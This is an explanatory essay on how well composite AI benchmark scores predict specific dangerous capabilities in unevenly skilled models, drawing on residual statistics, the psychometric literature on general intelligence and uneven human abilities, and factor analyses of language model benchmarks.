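# Whether aggregate capability scores can predict dangerous abilities in unevenly skilled AI models

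## Composite scores, dangerous abilities and what prediction means

An AI model's composite score is a single number, such as an average or a statistical index, that summarises the model's results on many tests. Developers quote these scores when they release models, evaluators use them to rank models, and officials use them to track how fast AI is advancing. Safety decisions usually depend on narrower abilities, such as whether a model can help somebody break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. The question is how well a composite score predicts those abilities.

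Two hypothetical models take the same ten tests. Model A scores 60 out of 100 on every one. Model B scores 56 on nine of them and 96 on the tenth, which measures how well a model finds ways into other people's software. Both average 60. A buyer who wants a general assistant can treat them as equals, but someone whose job is to keep attackers out needs to know about model B's 96, which the average doesn't show. If the testers had left out the tenth test, model B would have averaged 56 and looked weaker than model A.

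The pair is invented, but large gaps in this one skill do occur. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pooled about fifteen cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at turning known software weaknesses into working attacks. Many of the tests people first used to compare the two models didn't show this gap because scores were already too close to the maximum.

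### From many tests to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The simplest composite is the average of a model's benchmark scores. Because benchmarks use different units (percentages, chess-style ratings), analysts usually first rescale each benchmark's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Averaging also requires every model to have taken the same tests, but in practice models have taken different ones.

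The first principal component is a weighted average of benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to spread the models out as widely as possible along a single line. If models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on the others, that line captures most of the variation in scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in twelve benchmarks across 96 model configurations.

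Item response theory is a family of models that place test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty on one scale. It copes with gaps in the table, because a middling score on a hard test can count for more than a high score on an easy one. In the version that Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* documents, the predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores climb as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitted C is the composite; the Epoch Capabilities Index works this way.

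A benchmark left out of a composite score has no effect on it, however the score is calculated. Epoch AI notes that its general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and it had to add 34 more to build a cyber version. The choice of benchmarks can also change a study's conclusions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent the state of AI, relied on one index and then repeated its tests on two other scales. It reports that one of its three findings held on a scale built from human preferences but failed to replicate on a rival benchmark index.

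### What makes an ability dangerous

A dangerous ability is a skill that would let a model, or a person using it, cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or uncontrolled AI research. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By this definition, an impressive skill isn't necessarily dangerous, and the danger depends partly on who is using the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment, for example, is of little use to a person without centrifuges but may be quite useful to a state that has them.

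A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluators cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon, but they can check whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the steps. So even a dedicated test measures a dangerous ability only indirectly, and a composite score is a less direct measure than that test.

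Models have jagged profiles, meaning that their pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from that of humans. Their cyber skills run ahead of others, and CSIS suggests this is because the work happens entirely on computers and training favours skills whose results are easy to check.

A composite score can still predict the individual skills of jagged models if they are all jagged in the same way. If every model were strong at code and weak in the laboratory, a given rise in the composite would go with a predictable rise in each skill. Prediction becomes less reliable when models differ in their strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have mostly scored higher in software engineering than expected from their general index, and lower in mathematics, although for two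 recent versions the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point. A spike is a much larger departure of this kind, an ability far above what the composite would predict.

### Ranking, forecasting and ruling out

People ask a composite to do at least three different jobs, and it can be good enough for one and useless for another.

One use of prediction is to rank models by danger, typically to decide which of them need a closer look. Anthropic's policy includes something similar. The company publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed, which appears to be a comparison of overall capability. Ranking mistakes often do little harm, provided that a direct test follows. But such a rule could miss a model that has an ordinary overall score and is unusually strong in one dangerous ability.

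Forecasting when a dangerous ability will arrive also requires the link between that ability and the composite score to stay stable over time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If a cyber threshold corresponds to an index score 14 points above today's best model, the forecast is that models will reach it in one year. A new model whose cyber ability is seven points ahead of what its index score implies would bring that date forward by six months. Such a forecast can still be useful, but it is weaker for abilities that emerge only at greater scale. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that these abilities make extrapolation from smaller models much harder.

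Ruling out a danger is the most demanding use of a score. A ranking or forecast can be useful if it is right on average, but a claim of safety has to hold in the worst case and for every dangerous ability, including any that nobody has thought to test. Scores can also understate ability. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the testers used poor prompts or tools, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out the best a model can do. Evaluations therefore give lower bounds on ability, while ruling out a danger requires an upper bound.

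The usual remedy is to require a large margin of safety between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts arguments that a model is simply unable to cause a catastrophe, but counts them as conservative only if the developer can show such a margin, since later tools might add to the model's abilities. For leading models, that margin has been shrinking. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

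The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can sign, contains both a careful and a looser version of ruling out dangerous abilities. The careful version relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on the relevant benchmarks must *all* be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. Model B above would fail this condition on its tenth test, whatever its average. The looser version, in Commitment 6, exempts a model from security duties if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. "Inferior" is clear enough when one model trails the other in everything, but it has no obvious meaning when an unevenly skilled model trails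 on most skills and leads on the one that matters.

### The arithmetic of the residual

How much a composite leaves open depends on how closely it correlates with the dangerous ability. Let G be a model's general score and H its level of one dangerous ability, both rescaled so that across the population of models they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Let r be the correlation between them. The best straight-line prediction of H from G is then rG. That prediction has variance r², and H has variance 1, so the part left over has variance 1 − r². Hence

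H = rG + √(1 − r²) · E

where E has a mean of zero, a standard deviation of one and no correlation with G. The second term is the residual, the part of the ability that remains unexplained once the composite score is known.

The residual's standard deviation is the square root of the unexplained variance, which makes it larger than most people would guess. At r = 0.9, the composite G explains 81% of the variance in H, but the residual's standard deviation is still 0.44, so knowing G reduces the uncertainty about H by a little more than half. At r = 0.7, the residual's standard deviation is 0.71.

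A model one standard deviation above average has G = 1. At r = 0.9, its expected H is 0.9, so it crosses a capability threshold at H = 1.5 only if its residual E is at least 0.6, or 1.38 standard deviations of E. If E follows a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 8%. At r = 0.7, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 13%.

Ruling out many dangerous abilities is harder than ruling out one. Suppose there are twenty, each with a threshold at 1.5 and an independent residual. At r = 0.9, the model has a 0.916 chance of staying below any one threshold. The chance that it stays below all twenty is 0.916^20, or about 17%, so the chance that it exceeds at least one is about 83%.

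| Correlation r | Expected H at G = 1 | Standard deviation of residual | Chance that one ability is over 1.5 | Chance that at least one of twenty is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 8% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 12% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 13% | 94% |

Twenty is an illustrative number. The European code lists fourteen kinds of capability as potential sources of systemic risk, and using fourteen would give 71% at r = 0.9. These figures count thresholds crossed but don't measure harm, since some harms need only one strong ability while others need several in sequence.

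The same formula shows why the three jobs differ so much in difficulty. For ranking, a model half a standard deviation ahead of another in G will also be ahead in H about 77% of the time at r = 0.9, which is decent guidance on where to look first. For ruling out, suppose a regulator wants the chance of a crossing to be at most 1%. G must then be below about 0.54 with a single ability, and below about 0.07 with twenty. With twenty abilities, the composite can therefore clear only models that are no better than barely above average, and people seldom worry about those models.

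This analysis rests on assumptions that are false to some degree, the first being that residuals are normally distributed. If they have heavy tails instead, with most models close to prediction and a few very far from it, the normal curve may overstate the chance of modest surprises and can badly understate the chance of extreme ones. Under one standard heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance), the 8% falls to about 5%. But with the threshold at H = 2.5, the chance is about 0.4%, compared with 0.01% under the normal curve.

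The 83% is probably too high because it assumes the residuals are independent. A model that is unexpectedly good at finding software flaws is likely to be unexpectedly good at exploiting them too, so crossings tend to occur together in the same model. If every pair of the twenty residuals correlated at 0.5, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 47%, which is still far too high to rule out a dangerous ability.

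The correlation r is the least certain input. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 between its index and the benchmarks that go into it, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. It reports a median of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 0.68 when the two come from different categories. The 0.90 is inflated because each benchmark is part of the index, so a lower value seems more realistic for an ability the index doesn't include. If all the pairwise correlations were 0.68, an average over a large pool of benchmarks would correlate with an outside benchmark at about 0.82, the square root of 0.68, and the chance of crossing one threshold would be about 12%.

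Release dates inflate r as well. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will agree about models released years apart. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a capability measure that correlates at 0.93 with Epoch's and at 0.88 with release date, and remarks that almost any competent measure would pass such checks. Suppose G and H each correlate at 0.88 with date and at 0.9 with each other. Treated as ordinary correlations, these figures imply a correlation of (0.9 − 0.88²) / (1 − 0.88²), or about 0.56, among models of the same date. An evaluator who uses the 0.9 from a sample spanning several years to compare models released this season will estimate the chance in the example at 8% instead of about 13%.

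Noise in the benchmarks has the opposite effect, lowering the measured correlation below the correlation between the underlying abilities and making the composite look like a worse guide than it is. It is hard to know which error is larger for any particular dangerous ability, because few models have been tested on both scales and those were not chosen at random.

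## The general factor in human intelligence and people with uneven abilities

Psychologists have argued for more than a century over how well IQ, a single composite score, predicts particular skills. They have tested hundreds of thousands of people and followed some of them for decades, so they know far more about uneven abilities in humans than anyone yet knows about those in AI models.

The argument began with the English psychologist Charles Spearman, whose *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) compared schoolchildren's marks in different subjects and also tested how well they could tell musical notes apart. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Researchers have since found it in many cultures and populations,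 as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* notes.

### Extracting a general factor

Spearman's correlations for four of the school subjects show how the method works.

| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.78 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |

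Suppose the subjects have only one thing in common, a general factor, which Spearman called g. Each subject has a loading, meaning its correlation with g, and the correlation between two subjects is then the product of their loadings. Multiply the correlation of classics with English by that of classics with mathematics, then divide by the correlation between English and mathematics. The loadings of English and mathematics cancel out, leaving the square of the loading for classics:

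0.78 × 0.70 / 0.64 = 0.85

The other two pairs of subjects give 0.96 and 0.86 for the same quantity. The average is 0.89, so the loading for classics is about 0.95. The same steps give 0.81 for English, 0.77 for mathematics and 0.65 for music. These four loadings reproduce all six correlations to within about 0.03. For example, the predicted correlation between mathematics and music is 0.77 × 0.65 = 0.50, and Spearman reported 0.51.

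g accounts for about 64% of the variance in the four subjects, calculated as the average of the squared loadings. The first principal component of the same table accounts for 72%, because it also includes some variance specific to single subjects.

The share is lower with more varied tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) puts it at 40–60% for typical intelligence tests. At 50%, the average test correlates with g at about 0.71. By the residual formula given earlier, a person's score on one test will then typically differ from the level that g predicts by 10 or 11 IQ points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

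One factor cannot account for all the correlations in most large sets of tests. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, even after allowing for g. John Carroll, an American psychologist, reanalysed more than 460 data sets for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged the results in three layers, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, about eight broad abilities in the middle, and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and crystallised ability (acquired knowledge). Other psychologists later merged Carroll's scheme with an older one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, and the resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll model guides the design of most modern IQ tests. Conway and colleagues think the model is an excellent description of how scores correlate, but object to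 calling it a theory of intelligence because it does not explain what people's minds do when they take a test.

### Four explanations of the same correlations

The simplest explanation is that g is a real property of the mind or brain, which varies between people and affects their performance on every test. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare the tests, on this view, to cheap thermometers whose readings agree because they all respond to the same temperature. They contrast this with an economic index, which summarises the performance of many companies without causing it. A century of research has not produced agreement on what the general property would be.

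Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If all bonds vary equally between people, the correlation between two tests of the same size is the share of bonds they have in common. For example, if each test draws on a random half of all the bonds, any two tests share half of their bonds and correlate at 0.5, even though no general ability exists.

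In the mutualism model, skills help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation, for instance, and following explanations builds vocabulary. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed equations that ecologists use for species living in the same lake. Skill i, at level xᵢ, grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

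Here aᵢ sets how fast the skill grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the help that it gets from skill j. The sum runs over all the other skills. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each skill ends at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. The main simulation had 1,000 people with sixteen skills each. The limits were uncorrelated, and every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05. Solving the sixteen equations gives

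xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2S) / 1.05

where S is the sum of that person's sixteen limits. Because S appears in every skill, any two skills correlate at about 0.51. One person may have a high S because of an exceptional memory, and another because of a gift for language, so two people with the same IQ need not have any particular strength in common.

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which is related to Thomson's idea. Many tests draw on the same few attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and each test also draws on verbal, spatial or other specialised processes. No single process is necessary for every test. A strength can make up for a weakness within one of these groups but not across them, so the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of meeting each group's demands. Someone who meets a puzzle's spatial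 demands 90% of the time but its attention demands only 30% of the time will solve 27% of such puzzles. The same weak attention will also lower that person's verbal scores. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway therefore treat IQ as something that emerges from several abilities, without assuming a general intelligence behind them.

All four explanations predict a positive manifold, and a general factor will emerge from any of them. Kovacs and Conway simulated test results from their theory without including a general ability, and a model with a general factor at the top fitted the data. Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated skills that did not interact but whose limits correlated at 0.5, as a real g would make them. The resulting correlations looked the same as those from mutualism. In the simplest case, algebra shows that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model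 with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations. Collecting more test scores of the same sort can't settle which explanation is right.

### Training one skill alone

The explanations imply different results when a single skill changes. If g is a real common cause, practising one test should improve scores on that test only, because practice does not change g. On Thomson's view, the gains depend on what practice changes. If it strengthened all the bonds that one test uses, another test sharing half of them would gain half as much. Under process overlap theory, better attention would improve scores on almost all tests, while better spatial processing would help mainly with spatial tests.

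Mutualism predicts that some of the gain will spread to other skills. In the sixteen-skill example, raising one skill's limit enough to lift that skill by one point also lifts each of the other fifteen by about 0.17 points. But a temporary boost that leaves the limit unchanged will fade, since the skills' final levels do not depend on their starting levels.

One skill can improve greatly without improving a similar one. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, trained an undergraduate of average intelligence to repeat strings of digits. After about 230 hours of practice over twenty months, his span rose from 7 digits to 79. He learned to code the digits as running times and other familiar numbers. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span dropped back to about six.

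Larger studies also find that training rarely improves distant skills. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 332 samples with 21,968 participants, who had practised working-memory tasks, video games, music, chess or exercise games. Training improved closely related skills. The average benefit to distant skills was 0.12 standard deviations, and it fell to zero when the analysis corrected for unpublished studies and included only trials whose control groups also did some activity. Good chess players tend to be cleverer than average, but *Does Far Transfer Exist?* attributes this mainly to cleverer people taking up chess and doing well at it.

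This counts against any version of mutualism or bonds theory that predicts large, quick gains elsewhere. But mutualism is mainly a theory of how children develop over years, and most training programmes are much shorter. Stine-Morrow, Manavbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Looking for transfer in all the wrong places*, add that before-and-after tests measure only how well a person does on a first attempt at an unpractised task. Such tests would miss an improvement in how quickly the person learns the task.

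Schooling is a longer intervention, and it does raise IQ. A review of 42 data sets found that an extra year adds 1 to 5 points, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, asked which abilities account for the gain. Most of their 1,091 Scottish participants had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and the group took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared three statistical models, all of which allowed for IQ at 11. The best-fitting model linked years of education directly to seven of the ten tests, with no link to g.

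That seems to support the view that g is real and hard to change, but *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that it is also what one would expect if g merely emerges from narrower skills. In that case, education could act only on the narrow skills, which might then improve one another. Direct evidence that skills improve one another is mixed. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* followed children from age 7 to 13 and found that those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in non-verbal reasoning, and that those with better non-verbal reasoning made greater gains in vocabulary, with effects between 0.13 and 0.28. But *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* disputes a similar finding from 160 Chinese schoolchildren.

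Brain injuries can also change one skill alone. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability using evidence*, report that damage to one area of the cortex causes local deficits and leaves other abilities largely intact. They argue that this contradicts mutualism and most sampling models, because losing one process ought to harm all the skills connected to it. Van der Maas and colleagues had already answered this objection in 2006. A skill may need another to develop but stop depending on it later, much as people rely on short-term memory when learning to drive but not afterwards. An adult's injury would then be weak evidence about how the correlations arose.

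The dispute remains open, and parts of several explanations may be true. The safer lesson for predicting a particular skill comes from the digit-span experiment, which showed that a correlation found among people with ordinary experience can fail badly for someone who has trained hard on one thing.

### Savants, autistic people and everybody else

Savants have an outstanding skill that contrasts sharply with their general level of ability. *The Mind of a Savant* (Smith and Tsimpli, 1995) describes Christopher, a man who could read, write or translate some fifteen to twenty languages but could not live independently. In his early teens he had a non-verbal IQ of 42, and as an adult he scored 121 on a test of English vocabulary. If the two abilities correlate at 0.6 and follow a normal distribution, a non-verbal score of 42 predicts a vocabulary score of about 65, with a standard deviation of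 12, and fewer than two in a million people with his non-verbal score should reach 121.

Christopher's case is a poor guide to how often this happens, because researchers wrote about him for being so unusual. *Savant Skills in Autism* (Howlin, Goode and colleagues, 2009) examined 137 autistic people who had not been chosen for their talents. It counted skills that parents described as far above both the person's general level and the population norm. It also counted scores on single parts of a Wechsler IQ test that were at least one standard deviation above the population average and two above the person's own average. Thirty-nine people, or 28%, met at least one of these criteria, though most of their abilities were much less exceptional than Christopher's.

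For autistic people, even the estimate of general ability can depend heavily on the test. Dawson, Soulières and colleagues (2007), in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence*, gave 38 autistic children both a Wechsler scale and Raven's Progressive Matrices. The Wechsler scale combines many tasks, including vocabulary and questions about social conventions. Raven's is a set of visual patterns with a missing piece, and psychologists often treat it as one of the best single measures of g. The children scored on average at the 56th percentile on Raven's and the 26th on the Wechsler scale, and for some the gap exceeded 70 percentile points. A third of the children scored in the range of intellectual disability on the Wechsler scale, but only 5% did on Raven's. A comparison group of non-autistic children showed no such gap.

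Percentiles make the average gap look bigger than it is because scores bunch in the middle of the range. Moving from the 26th to the 56th percentile takes only about 12 IQ points. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence Revisited* (Bölte, Dziobek and Poustka, 2009), a later study of 48 autistic people, also found a smaller effect. Only participants with Wechsler IQs below 85 scored higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler. Neither result shows which test better measures an autistic child's general ability. That depends partly on whether the same score means the same thing in autistic and non-autistic children, a condition called measurement invariance.

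Ordinary people also have uneven abilities, though less strikingly so. *Verbal-Performance IQ Discrepancies on the WISC-R* (Kaufman, 1976) examined the 2,200 American children whose results set the norms for one Wechsler test. Their verbal and non-verbal IQs differed by 9.7 points on average, and about a quarter of the children had a gap of 15 points or more. Recent Wechsler tests report four or five index scores, which makes large gaps even more likely. If four indexes all correlate with one another at 0.6 and scores are normally distributed, a person's best and worst scores will differ by 19 or 20 points on average, and 44% of people will have a gap above 20, so a gap of that size is quite normal.

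Spearman suspected that unevenness grows with ability. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), he reported that twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.78 among 22 children with intellectual disabilities, but only 0.47 among 78 other children. He called this the law of diminishing returns, by analogy with economics. If a single factor with equal loadings produced those correlations, the part of each test score that the factor didn't explain would have a standard deviation of 0.47 in the first group and 0.73 in the second. IQ would then predict particular skills much less accurately in able people.

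Process overlap theory gives a reason to expect this. Because the chance of success is the product of the chances of meeting each demand, a slight improvement in attention raises a person's scores by a larger proportion when attention is the weak point. If the chance of meeting a demand follows the usual S-shaped curve, the proportional gain is seven times as large for someone who meets the attention demands 30% of the time as for someone who meets them 90% of the time. Differences in attention would therefore move all the scores of low-ability people together, while the scores of able people would depend more on their specialised skills.

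The evidence for the law is mixed. Detterman and Daniel (1989), in *Correlations of Mental Tests with Each Other and with Cognitive Variables*, found correlations up to twice as high at the bottom of the ability range as at the top. But van der Maas and colleagues concluded from the literature up to 2006 that researchers had not replicated the effect consistently. The tests themselves may produce some of the effect. If a test is too easy, able people's scores crowd together near the maximum and correlate less with everything else. *Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns: A Statistical Artifact?* (Murray, Dixon and Johnson, 2013) showed that such lopsided score distributions can produce the pattern even when g matters equally at every ability level.

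### Whether the profile adds to prediction

For decades, school psychologists have used a child's high and low scores on IQ subtests to diagnose learning problems and recommend teaching methods. The American psychologists Marley Watkins and Gary Canivez have spent much of their careers arguing that this practice has little support.

In *Incremental Validity of WISC-III Profile Elevation, Scatter, and Shape Information*, Watkins and Glutting (2000) studied 1,118 ordinary pupils and 538 in special education. They used each child's average score, the scatter among the scores, and the profile's shape, meaning its pattern of high and low scores, to predict achievement in reading and mathematics. Among the ordinary pupils, the average score alone correlated with achievement at 0.72 to 0.75. Scatter added no predictive power, and shape explained a further 5% to 8% of the variance, mostly through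 unsurprising patterns such as low arithmetic scores accompanying weak mathematics. In *Incremental Criterion Validity of WAIS-IV Factor Index Scores*, Canivez (2013) similarly found that full-scale IQ accounted for most of a later test's predictive power and that the index scores added little.

Subtest profiles are also unstable. Watkins and Canivez (2004), in *Temporal Stability of WISC-III Subtest Composite Strengths and Weaknesses*, compared the results of 579 pupils who took the same test twice, nearly three years apart. The strengths and weaknesses identified the first time recurred at about the rate expected by chance.

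Measurement error explains much of this. Take two subtests, each with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. If they correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference between them is

(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60

while the reliability of their average is 0.87. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what they share and keeps all the noise. Short subtests can therefore give a good estimate of IQ and a poor estimate of the profile. With longer tests, each with a reliability of 0.95, the difference would have a reliability of 0.90.

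Ability profiles appear much more useful for prediction in research on gifted young people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, has followed people who scored exceptionally well on the SAT, a university entrance exam, before they turned 13. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, tracked 2,409 of them for more than 25 years. They added each person's mathematical and verbal scores to measure overall level, and used the difference between the two to measure what they called tilt. People with a higher overall level had more accomplishments of every kind, and tilt predicted the fields in which they achieved them. Those who leaned towards mathematics were more likely to hold patents or academic posts in science and engineering, while those who leaned towards the verbal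 side were more likely to publish novels or hold posts in the humanities. This fits the broader view in *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) that specific abilities refine long-term forecasts based on general intelligence.

The two lines of research disagree less than they seem to, because they predict different things. Suppose mathematical ability (M) and verbal ability (V) are rescaled to have the same variance, and their correlation is r. Level (M + V) and tilt (M − V) are then uncorrelated, so even a perfect measure of level carries no linear information about tilt. How much tilt matters depends on the outcome. If the outcome depends equally on M and V, as overall school performance roughly does, tilt explains none of its variance. If it depends only on M, tilt explains (1 − r)/2 of the variance, or 20% when r is 0.6. If it depends on which ability is stronger,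 as a choice between physics and literature might, tilt explains all of the variance that ability can explain.

The choice of participants also made tilt look more important in the study of gifted youth. Nearly all of them were in the top 1% for ability, which narrowed the differences in level, and they could qualify with an exceptional score in either subject, which widened the differences in tilt. But *Ability Tilt on the SAT and ACT Predicts Specific Abilities and College Majors* (Coyle, Purcell and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in a broad sample of young Americans. Students with a mathematical tilt tended to choose science and engineering degrees, and those with a verbal tilt tended to choose the humanities.

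Tilt predicts careers partly because people choose what they do. Wang, Eccles and Kenny (2013), in *Not Lack of Ability but More Choice*, studied 1,490 college-bound Americans. Among those with strong mathematical skills, the ones who also had strong verbal skills were less likely to go into science or engineering than those with moderate verbal skills. Both groups could do the mathematics, but those with strong verbal skills had more alternatives. Tilt is therefore a better guide to what a person will choose than to what they can do, which is better judged from the mathematics score itself.

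A profile also leaves out any ability that its tests don't cover, and the SAT has no test of spatial ability. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2009), in *Spatial Ability for STEM Domains*, used data on about 400,000 American high-school students whom researchers followed up eleven years after they finished school. Spatial ability helped predict who went into science and engineering, even after allowing for mathematical and verbal ability. Of the students in the top 1% for spatial ability, 70% were outside the top 1% in both mathematical and verbal ability, so a talent search that relied on those two scores would have missed them.

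## Factor analyses of language model test results

Since 2023, researchers have applied Spearman's approach to language models. Each row in the table of scores is a model instead of a child, and each column is a benchmark instead of a school subject. Nearly every study finds a positive manifold, but they differ on how many factors explain it. It is also unclear whether a general factor means the same thing in models as in people.

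### Models as test-takers

Suppose every benchmark's scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. With k factors, a model's score on one benchmark is

z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λₖfₖ + e

The f's are the model's levels on the factors, and e is the part of the score specific to this benchmark, including noise. Each λ is a loading, as in Spearman's method. When the factors are uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. With only one factor, a loading of 0.9 leaves 19% of a benchmark's variance unexplained, and a loading of 0.6 leaves 64%.

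The analyst has to choose k, the number of components to keep, and most rules for choosing it start from eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component, scaled so that each benchmark contributes one unit. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one, since such a component explains more variance than a single benchmark contributes. In parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, the analyst fills many tables of the same size with random numbers, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the components whose real eigenvalues are larger than the random ones.

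*AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, covered 83 models and six creative domains. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix was 4.89, or 81.5% of the total of six, whereas in 95% of 1,000 random tables it was no more than 1.53. The other five eigenvalues summed to only 1.11, so one factor was enough to summarize the scores.

When the first principal component explains a large share of the variance in benchmark scores, this mostly reflects a high average correlation between the benchmarks. If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains r + (1 − r)/p of the variance. With 22 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.84, the share is 85%.

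Models also differ from people in ways that affect the statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, gives three reasons to doubt that models form a population that can be sampled representatively. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. The population of models changes much faster than any human population. A model's size, which its developer chooses, strongly affects its performance on most tasks.

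### From three factors to one

The first of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from a test suite called HELM. The models had between 400 million and 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, indicated three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. Together the three explained 82% of the variance.

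Larger models tended to score higher on all three factors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). This suggests that one change in training can improve one ability and weaken another, although the study compared existing models and did not run an experiment.

With so few models, the fit was poor by the usual standards, though a second, Bayesian analysis produced much the same three factors. The reasoning factor depended heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. Based on the published scores, these two models account for 78% of the factor's variance, so it mainly describes how they differed from the other models available at the time.

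Later that year, Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, reported a single factor that explained 85% of the variance in test scores. The main sample was all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. A second sample of 88 models on ten different language tests gave the same percentage. Parallel analysis of the main sample pointed to two factors, but Ilić rejected the second because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and was the main factor for only one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. TruthfulQA had a loading of 0.57 on the general factor, which left 68% of its variance unexplained, while most of the other tests had loadings above 0.9.

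Ilić also dropped the hardest subtests, keeping only those on which at least 80% of models scored clearly above chance. This is statistically reasonable because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it excludes abilities that only a few models have. A dangerous ability is likely to be one of these when it first appears.

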